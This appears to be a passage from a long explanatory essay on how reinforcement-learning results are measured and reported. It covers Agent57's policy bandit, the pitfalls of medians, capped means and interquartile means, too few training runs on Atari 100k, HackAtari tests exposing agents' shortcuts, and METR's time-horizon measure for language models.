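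Badia and colleagues corrected both averages in the published version, but they still describe MuZero as having the highest mean and median, although R2D2 (bandit) now has both. In the same sentence, they cite MuZero's 27,469% at Beam Rider as an example of its strength.

### How Agent57 chooses a policy

Like Never Give Up, on which it builds, Agent57 uses one system to learn a family of 32 policies. Each policy combines a weight on a novelty bonus, from 0 to 0.3, with a discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 gives weight to roughly the next 100 decisions, or 7 seconds of play, and one of 0.9999 to roughly the next 10,000, or 11 minutes. Horizons are short for the policies with the largest novelty weights and long for those with the smallest.

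Never Give Up used all its policies equally often. Agent57 chooses among them with a bandit algorithm, a method for repeatedly picking from options whose payoffs are unknown (the name comes from slot machines). It trains with 256 copies of the game running in parallel, and each copy does the following:

1. At the start of a game, it picks a policy at random half of the time.
2. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of *average recent score + 1/√N*, where N is how often it has used that policy in its last 160 games. The second term favours policies it has seldom tried.
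3. It plays the whole game with that policy and records the points earned, leaving out the curiosity bonus.

The bonus therefore affects how each policy learns, but only the game's points determine which policies the agent uses more often. Because old results drop out after 160 games, the choice can change as the agent improves. Badia and colleagues found that Agent57 settled quickly on a long horizon at Skiing and mostly kept to an exploratory policy with a short horizon at H.E.R.O. At Gravitar and Crazy Climber, it began with exploratory policies and then moved to longer horizons.

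Choosing the horizon separately for each game helped with the weakest games because they needed settings that would have lowered scores on other games. R2D2 with a long fixed horizon (a discount factor of 0.9999) came close to the tester at Skiing. (According to the paper's text, it surpassed the tester, but the listed score of −4,596 is slightly worse.) But when R2D2 used that setting for every game, its training became very unstable and its final scores were worse. Adding the bandit, which chooses the horizon for each game, to a version of R2D2 without a curiosity bonus raised the number of games above the tester from 52 to 54, and its mean score from 3,518% to 5,462%. It still failed at Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore.

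Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate future points and future novelty. Never Give Up used one network for both, which may explain its failure at Surround. Trapping the opponent in that game earns a point but restarts the round, so a policy that seeks novelty does better by leaving the opponent alone. The single network had to represent two very different sets of values, and the policy meant to score points learned badly. With separate networks, Never Give Up's score rose from about the level of random play to 9.77 out of 10.

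### The case for reporting the weakest games

In a post on the company's website, Badia and colleagues argued that general ability means doing well enough on a wide enough range of tasks, and that an average measures performance but not range. They imagined an agent that scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on eight. It has a higher mean (240%) and median (200%) than an agent that scores 150% on all twenty, but a lower 5th percentile (0%). They added that average Atari scores had climbed for years while scores on the bottom 5% of games had hardly improved, and that agents published in 2019 were struggling with the same games as the agents of 2012.

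The argument is sound but incomplete, because the 5th percentile is unaffected by an agent's two worst results. With 57 games, it falls between the third-worst and fourth-worst. Agent57's 5th percentile would still be 116.67% if it had scored zero at Skiing and Freeway, its two weakest games. R2D2 (bandit) has a 5th percentile of 93% although it scored 0 points at Pitfall.

Every failure lowers the capped mean, but a few failures lower it only slightly. The capped mean also counts scores below zero as zero, so MuZero's −101% at Skiing lowers it no more than its 0% at Montezuma's Revenge. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* lists MuZero's capped mean as 87% instead of 89.9%. Counting negative scores in full gives 87%.

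### What "above human on all 57 games" covers

As with DQN, the researchers trained Agent57 from scratch for each game, so its result comes from 57 trained agents, each of which plays only one game.

The scores are also the best of many measurements. During training, a separate program repeatedly tested the agent and averaged its scores over 50 games. Badia and colleagues averaged these results over six training runs and reported the highest value reached at any point. The maximum of a series of noisy measurements tends to be higher than the agent's true level. This can't change the conclusion for Solaris, where Agent57 scored 387%. But at Skiing, Agent57 beat the human tester by only 134 points, and the paper gives a spread of ±608. At Private Eye, the lead was 10,145 points and the spread ±29,515. "Above human" on those two games describes the average of six runs at its highest point, and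 a repeat of the experiment could easily find Agent57 below the tester on one of them.

MuZero's scores are averages over 1,000 test games per title, so the comparison with Agent57 is not quite even. Neither agent faced sticky actions, which Go-Explore's developers raised as an objection.

Agent57 outscored the tester on 51 games, as many as MuZero ever did, within its first 5 billion frames, or about two and a half years of continuous play at normal speed. The other six games took longer, with Skiing last at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to Skiing's long horizon, because total rewards over a long horizon vary a great deal and the agent needs more examples to learn from them.

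### The same mark with less data

Two years later, MEME passed the tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* describes it as a modified Agent57. Its main changes are:

- All 32 policies learn from every game played, where Agent57 trained only the policy that had played it.
- The agent computes its learning targets with its current network instead of an older copy, so news of a rare reward spreads faster. A safeguard ignores updates that would push the estimates too far from the older copy.
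- The network is deeper, and the agent reuses each stored experience more often.

The "200x" in the title is the ratio of 78 billion to 390 million frames, the amounts the two agents needed to master the last game each of them mastered. This ratio is accurate for the time needed to complete the whole suite but far too high for a typical game. The saving on individual games ranged from 9-fold at Road Runner to 721-fold at Skiing, with a median of 35-fold.

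MEME's developers report similar results with sticky actions, which addresses one of the objections to Agent57. But they still trained MEME separately on each game, as Agent57 was, and they name a single network that plays them all as a goal for future work. They also tuned its settings on eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing, Solaris and Surround. These five games help decide the lowest percentiles, so MEME's strong results there are partly results on its tuning set.

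Average scores and results on the weakest games also favor different agents at smaller training budgets. After 200 million frames, the amount DQN had, MEME scored above the human tester on 54 games and a data-efficient version of MuZero did so on 49. But MuZero had the higher median score, at 1,006% against MEME's 848%.

Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, described their agent GDI-H3 as comparable to Agent57 with 500 times less data. Its mean score after 200 million frames was 9,620%, twice Agent57's, and it beat 22 human world records. But in scores Fan and colleagues later listed, apparently for the same agent, it fell below the human tester on at least five games, with 3% on Pitfall and 22% on Private Eye. GDI-H3 is comparable to Agent57 on average scores, but it clearly falls short of Agent57's most notable result, which was beating the tester on all 57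 games.

### What a cap hides

An agent that beats the baseline on every game has a capped mean of 100%, the maximum. Agent57 and MEME both have that score, so the capped mean can't distinguish them. It also hides large differences between agents on games where both beat the baseline. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero scored 243,401 points and Agent57 scored 63,994. Those scores are 84% and 22% of the human world record, but both count as 100% in a capped mean. Badia and colleagues acknowledged that MuZero's results showed Agent57 had much room to improve, and that all agents at the time were far from the best possible play on some games.

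A game's maximum score can also limit low percentiles. The highest possible scores at Skiing, Pong and Surround are 108%, 118% and 121% on the tester scale, and all three games are among Agent57's five lowest results. Its 5th percentile of 117% therefore mostly reflects how little any agent can outscore the tester in those games, and MEME's 5th percentile of 119% is not evidence that it plays the hard games better than Agent57.

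A capped score also inherits any weakness in the human baseline. A cap protects against the Time Pilot problem, because an agent that far exceeds the tester gets 100% whichever human score the researchers use. But 100% can mean very different levels of play in different games. At Skiing, the tester covered 92% of the distance from random play to a perfect run, so an agent must be nearly flawless to reach the cap. At Space Invaders, the tester covered only about 0.25% of the distance from random play to the world record, so Agent57 received 100% after covering about 8%.

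## Atari 100k: rankings that rested on too few runs

A learning algorithm produces a better or worse agent each time it trains, partly because the network's starting values and the agent's early actions are random. The statistics so far leave out this variation. To reduce its effect, researchers train several agents from scratch on each game and average their scores. Each attempt is called a run, and most papers report three to ten.

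The problem is especially serious on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an agent only 100,000 steps in each, or 400,000 frames, compared with DQN's 200 million. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as two to three hours of play, though at normal speed it comes to 111 minutes. That is close to the tester's two hours of practice, so the complaint that agents practise far longer than people doesn't apply here. With so little experience, a lucky discovery early in a run can greatly change the final score.

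Most published results on Atari 100k came from three or five runs per game. In a 2021 study, Agarwal and colleagues trained five recent algorithms built on Rainbow (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. With a sixth variant and some repeats, this came to 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of processor time. To simulate what a team with a smaller budget would have reported, they drew a few runs at random from the 100, calculated the median score across the games, and repeated this 100,000 times.

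### Why a median from a few runs misleads

Researchers usually summarised Atari 100k results with the median score across games, which depends on the one or two games in the middle when games are ranked by score. With few runs, chance affects which games those are.

Suppose an algorithm always scores 40% on one game and 90% on another. On a third game it scores 0% in half of its runs and 100% in the other half, so its true average is 50%. With unlimited runs, the median of the three average scores is 50%. With one run per game, the median is equally likely to be 40% or 90%. Those two results average 65%, so the estimate is biased as well as noisy. With five runs per game, the average estimate is 54%.

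The same thing happened with the real algorithms. SPR's expected median moved by 3 percentage points between 5 runs and 100, about 36% of its 8-point lead over a version of DrQ with standard settings. The size and direction of the bias varied between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel out when they are compared. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a trustworthy median needs 50 to 100 runs per game, while many researchers had assumed that 20 or 30 were enough.

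They also compared SPR with a hypothetical algorithm whose scores were SPR's own, raised by a fixed percentage. It took 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% one. Even when both sets of scores came from SPR unchanged, the two medians could differ by 20% with 100 runs each.

### Comparisons that weakened

Several published improvements looked doubtful after this reanalysis, which also covered the full Atari suite and Procgen, a set of 16 other games.

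| Claimed improvement | Benchmark | Result of the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| OTR over DER | Atari 100k | DER may be the better algorithm |
| CURL over DER | Atari 100k | CURL's score was the best of ten evaluations during training; scored the same way, DER is far ahead |
| SUNRISE over DER | Atari 100k | SUNRISE's score used the best of eight settings for each game, which explains much of its lead |
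| M-IQN over Rainbow | Full suite | The plausible ranges for the two medians overlap heavily |
| C51 over DQN | Full suite | The ranges overlap heavily when DQN uses a newer training method |
| UCB-DrAC over PLR | Procgen | UCB-DrAC has only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR on a random game |

The CURL and SUNRISE results are also examples of best-result reporting, which had raised DQN's scores too. More runs would not have fixed those two comparisons, because the algorithms were evaluated under different rules.

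One algorithm can be better than another even if their ranges overlap. SPR's lead over DER, for example, was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became clear with more.

### Ways to show the uncertainty

Agarwal and colleagues recommend three tools for researchers who can do only a few runs. This invented example has two algorithms, two games and three runs per game, with human-normalised scores in per cent.

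| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | 20, 30, 160 | 80, 90, 100 | 80 |
| Algorithm Y | 40, 50, 60 | 75, 85, 95 | 67.5 |

A **stratified bootstrap interval** estimates how much an aggregate score might change if researchers repeated the experiment. For Algorithm X, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw three scores at random from X's three scores on Game 1, allowing repeats. One draw might be 20, 20 and 30, and another 30, 160 and 160.
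2. Do the same for Game 2. Drawing separately for each game is what makes the method "stratified".
3. Calculate the mean over both games.
4. Repeat thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of the results.

The interval is about 53% to 123% for X and 61% to 74% for Y. Y's interval lies inside X's, so X's lead of 12.5 points is weak evidence that X is better. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because three runs are too few for the method to work well. On Atari 100k, the method gave good intervals with about ten runs per game.

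On a **performance profile**, which plots the share of runs above each score, the curves for X and Y cross. All six of Y's runs scored above 35%, but only four of X's did. Two of X's runs scored above 95%, and none of Y's did. X is therefore more likely than Y to produce a very good result, but also more likely to produce a very bad one. Outliers have little effect on a profile. If X's best run had scored 1,600% instead of 160%, X's mean would have been 320%, but its profile would not have changed below 160%.

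*Benchmarking Machine Learning with Performance Profiles*, a 2018 blog post by Ben Recht, applied a related kind of curve to the five-run results that Machado and colleagues published. The curves for DQN and for a simpler learner with hand-designed features crossed repeatedly, and Recht concluded that the two were essentially indistinguishable. That may go too far, since the curves of two quite different learners can also cross.

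The **probability of improvement** is the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen game. To estimate it, researchers compare every run of X with every run of Y on each game, counting a tie as half a win. X wins three of the nine comparisons on Game 1 and six of the nine on Game 2, so the average is 50%. By this measure, X is no better than Y, despite its higher mean. The measure doesn't reflect the size of a win, so it should accompany an aggregate score rather than replace it.

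### Uncertainty and spread

A narrow interval means that researchers know an algorithm's average well, but the next run may still be far from it. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) point out in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that intervals shrink as runs accumulate, while the spread between runs does not.

Researchers trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games and measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a share of each game's score range. Towards the end of training, this gap averaged 24% for DQN and 21% for Rainbow. Rainbow is still clearly the better algorithm, since its near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones. But the six improvements it adds to DQN did little to make training more predictable.

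Averages can also describe results that hardly ever occur. Tanaka and Mahmood found a simulated robotics task in which about 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and the failed runs fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the mean. A single trained agent's scores can also vary this much from game to game. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) had ten agents trained by one algorithm play 100 games each of Q\*bert. The mean was 2,425 points, but this was among the least common scores because most games ended well above or below it.

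### What the interquartile mean discards

The interquartile mean is much more reliable than the median when there are few runs. SPR's expected median changed by 5 points between 3 runs and 100, while its interquartile mean changed by only 0.6.

But on a suite of 57 games, the interquartile mean leaves out the lowest-scoring quarter, about 14 games, including all six on which MuZero fell below the tester. If MuZero had matched the tester on all six, they would still have been in its lowest quarter, and its interquartile mean would not have changed.

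On Atari 100k, the interquartile mean mostly discards whole games rather than unlucky runs. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists games in which almost all five runs fell in the same quarter, such as Private Eye and Seaquest at the bottom and Boxing and Krull at the top. A team trying to raise its interquartile mean would have little reason to improve its agent on either group of games.

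This also affects claims about human-level play. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues called their agent BBF superhuman on Atari 100k because its interquartile mean was above 100%. They compared it with EfficientZero, an earlier agent descended from MuZero.

| | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per game | 3 | 50 |
| Mean | 194.5% | 224.7% |
| Interquartile mean | 102.0% | 104.5% |
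| Median | 111.6% | 91.7% |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 37.1 | 34.4 |
| Games above the tester, out of 26 | 14 | 12 |

BBF lost to the tester on more games than it won. On Private Eye, it scored 40.5 points against the tester's 69,571. It averaged 26% or less on its six worst games, and its interquartile mean would be about the same if it had scored zero on all six. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that the interquartile mean is only an aggregate and that no agent had reached human level on all 26 games with so little play. They also found that the 29 other games they tested were much harder, so the choice of games also makes agents look better.

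Researchers still disagree about whether an aggregate score should ignore failed runs. *SUN* (2026) describes an exploration method that ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median, because some of its runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes. The paper treats this as a reason to prefer the interquartile mean, which reports typical performance. *R2R2* (2026), which describes a method for stabilizing training, takes the opposite view. The method helped mainly by preventing collapsed runs, so its lead was larger on the plain mean than on the interquartile mean, which hid the failures of competing methods.

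Both views are reasonable, because the two papers use the statistic for different purposes. The interquartile mean works well for comparing the typical performance of learning algorithms when runs take a lot of compute and a failed run loses only the time needed to repeat it. It is a poor choice for showing that an agent can handle every task, that training is reliable, or that no single ability is dangerously strong, because it drops the bottom and top quarters of the scores.

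For claims of that kind, researchers need to report the tails separately. Agarwal and colleagues suggest, among other statistics, the mean of the lowest quarter of runs, which the interquartile mean leaves out. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) pairs the interquartile mean with the optimality gap, and warns that which algorithm appears best also depends on the data and the tuning budget.

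Recent work on Atari 100k reports uncertainty better than the early papers did, but the number of runs has hardly changed. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF into one agent and raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%. Both versions used a training setting that needs less compute than the original. They give bootstrap intervals and a performance profile, but they trained each agent only five times per game. On Kangaroo, the new agent averaged 2,497 points with a standard deviation of 3,205.

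Feigenbaum and colleagues say the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, but one of them, Private Eye, requires both. Their agent averaged 60 points on it.

### Games that measure the same thing

More runs can't correct a bias in the choice of games. Suppose Agent P scores 100% on a maze game and 40% on a shooting game, while Agent Q scores 60% and 90%. Q has the higher mean, 75% against 70%. If the benchmark's designers add a second maze game that is almost identical to the first, P leads 80% to 70%, although neither agent has changed.

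Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging to remove this effect. They imagine a contest in which one player chooses a mix of agents to maximize the score, and an opponent chooses a mix of games to minimize it. Each game's weight is its share of the opponent's mix when neither player can do better by changing their own. Duplicating a game has no effect, because the copy only shares the original's weight.

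Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games, and the human tied with the best agents. They concluded that the suite leans towards games that agents are good at, and that this explained the reports of better-than-human performance.

But the weights in Nash averaging depend on which agents are compared, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the final ranking may rest on just a few games. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), both Nash averaging and plain averaging did poorly at recovering the overall ranking of eight players from samples of their Atari results. On 15 of the 57 games, the ranking was very different from the overall one. The tie with the human is therefore better evidence that the choice of games matters than that agents had failed to pass human level.

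Scores on many of the games are correlated, however. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) collected published scores for 62 algorithms and searched for the five games that best predict the median score over the whole suite. They chose Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert, which predict the median to within about 10%. Ten games account for 80% of the variation in log scores across all 57. The two most similar games were Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have nearly the same rules, and both are among the 26 games of Atari 100k.

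A small set of games like this makes more runs affordable. Aitchison and colleagues estimate that training Agent57 once on every game would cost between $31,000 and $110,000. But scores on their five games predict scores on hard-exploration games poorly, and algorithms that did well at Alien or Frostbite tended to do worse at Skiing. The researchers recommend testing agents on hard-exploration games individually when exploration matters.

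## Trained agents tested on altered games

High scores on familiar games don't show whether an agent is "human-level" in the third sense, having skill that carries over. The agent may have learned what a game is about or only what works in one fixed version of it. Sticky actions disturb an agent's timing but don't change the ball, the maze or the enemies. A stricter test is to change the game and see whether the trained agent can still play it.

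### Game modes and the first tests of DQN

Many Atari games came with several modes and difficulty levels, which players chose with switches on the console. Machado and colleagues added these to the Arcade Learning Environment in 2018. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) counts 414 combinations of mode and difficulty across 48 games.

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games, then tested it on nine variants without further training. They also trained DQN from scratch on each variant, and recorded the best score that an agent could get by repeating a single action. These are five of the nine results:

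| Game and change | DQN trained on the default version | DQN trained on the variant | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| H.E.R.O., start at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout, bricks invisible until hit | 43 | 68 | 2 |
| Space Invaders, shields move sideways | 259 | 754 | 193 |

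In the busier version of Freeway, the trained agent did worse than one that repeated a single action (presumably "up") regardless of traffic. In H.E.R.O., DQN could reach level 3 or 4 from the usual start. When started on level 5, which adds few new features, it scored about as much as an agent repeating one action. Farebrother and colleagues thought this suggested that DQN had memorised routes. DQN did better on the Breakout variant, where it scored almost two thirds of what it could have reached by training on that variant.

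The researchers also tested the Freeway agent on the variants after every 500,000 frames of training. On the variants with heavier traffic, its score first rose and then fell, while its score on the default version kept improving. Early training had taught the agent behavior that also worked on these variants, and later training replaced it with behavior specific to the default version. The other games did not show this pattern clearly.

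Some of these variants are harder than the default game, and a person might do worse on them too. A drop in score could therefore mean that the agent misunderstood the game, or that it understood the game but the variant was harder.

### Why one fixed game permits shortcuts

Pong shows how an agent can win without learning what a person would consider the point. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle and the ball are usually at about the same height. An agent could follow either of two rules:

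- move towards the height of the ball;
- move towards the height of the opponent's paddle.

On most screens the two rules lead to the same action and so earn the same points. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent using only points, so it does little to favour the first rule. More training on the same game doesn't help, because it supplies few examples in which the rules lead to different actions.

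*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, a trained agent could no longer catch the ball. A common inspection method, which maps the parts of the screen that influence the agent's choice, had not revealed the problem. The map highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The researchers corrected the fault in another kind of agent, which works from a list of objects and the relations between them, by deleting the opponent's position from the relations it could use. This forced the agent to follow the ball.

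### Making the games easier

The 2025 study *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* avoided the ambiguity of harder variants by mostly making games easier or changing only their appearance. A player who understands the original game should do at least as well on such a version. The researchers altered the games with HackAtari. Because the games' source code is not public, this software overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues introduced it in *HackAtari* (2024) with 50 alterations to 16 games, and by 2025 it offered more than 224 alterations.

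The researchers tested DQN, three of its variants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), and two agents that learn a policy more directly, PPO and IMPALA. All had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The tests covered 32 alterations of 17 games, and each agent played each version 30 times.

For comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

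In the altered Pong, a rally goes like this:

1. The agent hits the ball, and the opponent moves to meet it as usual.
2. The opponent returns the ball and then stops dead, instead of continuing to follow it.
3. The ball travels on at an angle, so its height soon differs from that of the opponent's paddle.
4. An agent that watches the ball moves to where it is heading. An agent that copies the opponent stays at the wrong height and misses.
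5. The opponent moves again only after the agent has hit the ball.

The change gives the opponent less time to get into position, so the game should be no harder. But DQN went from winning by about 19 points to losing by about 15 in a game played to 21.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb ladders to reach her joey at the top left of the screen. Monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. She earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. The altered version removes the monkeys and coconuts, so the player only has to walk to the ladders and climb to the top. DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19, while the human players' average rose from 460 to 2,431.

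| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
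| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA was the least affected of the six agents but still lost more than half its score on ten games. It was the second weakest of the six at ordinary Pong but by far the best at altered Pong.

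The researchers report that IMPALA remained superhuman on average across the altered games. That average is an interquartile mean, which excludes about the four lowest-scoring of the 17 games. IMPALA scored zero on altered versions of exactly four games (Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest).

### How far the comparison with people goes

The study compares changes in score, measured from the level of random play:

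change = (altered score above random − original score above random) / original score above random

In Pong, where random play scores −20.6, altering the game cut DQN's score from 39.6 points above random to 5.6, a loss of 86%. People's scores rose from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a gain of 55%, but that three-point difference is well within the margin of error, and they still lost heavily. They adapted only in the sense that they played the altered game about as badly as the original. In Frostbite and Kangaroo, by contrast, people finished far ahead of every agent.

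The conditions also favoured people. They always played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning, while the agents' policies were fixed. Some may have known what to expect, because a sample instruction page for Freeway includes the line "All cars are stopped". These advantages could explain small gains, but they are unlikely to explain why people's scores at Kangaroo rose fivefold while the agents' scores were near zero.

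Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo also removes the points for punching them, which makes rewards rare. When Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues trained PPO on this safe version from the start, for 10 million frames, it also scored zero. The earlier agents' collapse shows that they had never learned to rescue the joey, but it doesn't show that they would have learned to do so from the easier game. Pong is a clearer case, because PPO trained on the altered version won by about 18 points.

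### The case for the defence

One defense of the original agents is that nobody trained them to handle altered games. Researchers trained DQN to score points in one version of Pong, and it did. Copying the opponent is a good way to win that version. A person new to Kangaroo also already knows about ladders, falling objects, and mothers and their young, whereas the agent has only the pixels and the score.

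This reply is correct about the recorded scores, which the altered games don't change. But many readers inferred from those scores that an agent that plays as well as a person must understand the game as a person does, and the tests refute that. The 2015 DQN paper encouraged the inference by saying that agents must learn from what they see and use this to "generalize past experience to new situations". The 2025 researchers quote this phrase against it. The only new situations in the 2015 evaluation came from a few idle moves and random actions.

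The title of the 2025 study also overreaches. A footnote limits "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplified tasks of this kind, which is much narrower than what most readers will take "human intelligence" to mean.

### Does variety repair the weakness?

One remedy is to vary the game during training so that shortcuts stop working. Training on an altered game often restores the score. In the 2024 experiments, PPO's score at Ms. Pac-Man fell from 2,312 to 456 in a new maze, but an agent trained in that maze reached 2,228. This shows that the new maze is learnable, but not that the agent trained in it could handle a third maze.

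Varying the training levels helps only with the features that vary. In CoinRun, a platform game, the player has to reach a coin in a level that is newly generated each time. In the original training levels the coin was always at the far end, and agents learned to run to the end whether or not the coin was there. Researchers have to guess which shortcuts an agent might take in order to design useful variation, and nobody seems to have suspected the one in Pong until it showed up in a more transparent agent.

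Farebrother and colleagues tried a more general remedy, regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting every detail of its training data. They penalised large weights and randomly switched off parts of the network during training. The agent's score in the busier version of Freeway rose from 0.2 to 5.8, but its score in Breakout with invisible bricks fell from 43 to 31.

Regularisation was more useful as preparation for further training. After another 50 million frames on the busier Freeway, a regularised agent scored 25.4, while an agent trained only on that variant for 100 million frames scored 7.5. The regularised agent's first 50 million frames had taught it something reusable, though perhaps little more than a habit of moving up. Earlier training did not help on the hardest version of H.E.R.O. tested.

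Giving agents objects and their positions instead of raw pixels also partly helps. In the 2025 study, changes of colour hardly affected agents with this input, and the best of them lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Most changes to gameplay still caused large drops.

Training one network on many games would come closer to the generality of a human player, but it would not necessarily remove the shortcuts. If Pong is one of fifty fixed games, its opponent still follows the ball, and the network can still copy the opponent. Progress would have to come from knowledge that applies to more than one game. Machado and colleagues give the example of Space Invaders and Demon Attack, where a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at enemies above. The few attempts they reviewed generally needed a separate expert network first. They also warn that learning one game can make an agent worse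 at another if the two are too different. IMPALA's relative success in 2025 is not evidence for multi-game training, because it was trained separately on each game, as is usual.

### Castro's critique

Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that, after DQN's success, researchers got much more credit for raising scores than for explaining how agents learn. In Castro's view, this encourages methods that fit the benchmark too closely and are hard to use elsewhere. Most successful applications outside games have needed a team of specialists.

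Small choices that papers often leave out can have large effects. In Castro's experiments, DQN's scores depended heavily on whether training treated a lost life as the end of an episode. Two popular software libraries do this by default and two others don't. The ranking of DQN and Rainbow also changed with the subset of games. Castro therefore recommends stating such choices, tuning and testing on separate games, and analysing results game by game instead of relying on aggregates. A researcher whose method raises the average should ask which games improved, what they have in common and whether the gain holds under different settings.

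Castro says the Atari benchmark is still useful for finding out why methods work. Many researchers now consider it exhausted because scores are so high, and Castro accepts that it may be if the aim is to play Atari games well. But researchers know the games well, which makes odd results easier to spot. The games were originally chosen for their variety and independent design, and those reasons still hold. Researchers can also extend the games, for example by using the game modes, hiding parts of the screen or adding a joystick that moves continuously. Castro responds to the objection that language models have made video games irrelevant by saying that those models rest on decades of research done without them in mind.

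The altered games support this case because they produced new findings from a benchmark on which agents had long ago passed the human baseline. They also show that analyzing scores game by game is not enough, since a nearly perfect Pong score did not reveal the Pong shortcut. The HackAtari researchers warn that their own test could become less useful in the same way if developers start tuning agents to its alterations.

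Castro's introduction also repeats the early claim that DQN played arcade games "at superhuman levels". It gives the standard 200 million frames of training as about 38 hours of play, but the correct figure is about 38 days.

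## Time horizons and capability indices for general-purpose models

Unlike the Atari agents, general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series use a single network for many kinds of work, including writing code, solving mathematics problems and drafting reports. But they are far better at some kinds than at others, so a single rating can mislead here too.

Two ratings are now common. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks.

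### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it is hard to tell what a benchmark percentage means in practice. A score of 80% has no obvious meaning outside the test, but most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

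1. Collect well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks, and time them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour long.
3. Have the AI model attempt each task six times, with tools for running code.
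4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form, which follows from the formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% horizon, the value of t at which the model's chance of success is one half. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

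METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.81, which gives the rest of the curve:

| Time a human needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
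| 40 hours | 9% |

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It does not show how long a model can work unattended, and METR notes that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. The ratio depends on β, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a great deal in reliability. A model with GPT-5's 50% horizon and a β of 1.6 would have an 80% horizon of 58 minutes instead of 25. The two horizons can also grow at different rates. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, so GPT-5 increased the 50% horizon by about half and the 80% horizon by a quarter. Over many models, however, METR finds very similar growth trends for the two horizons.

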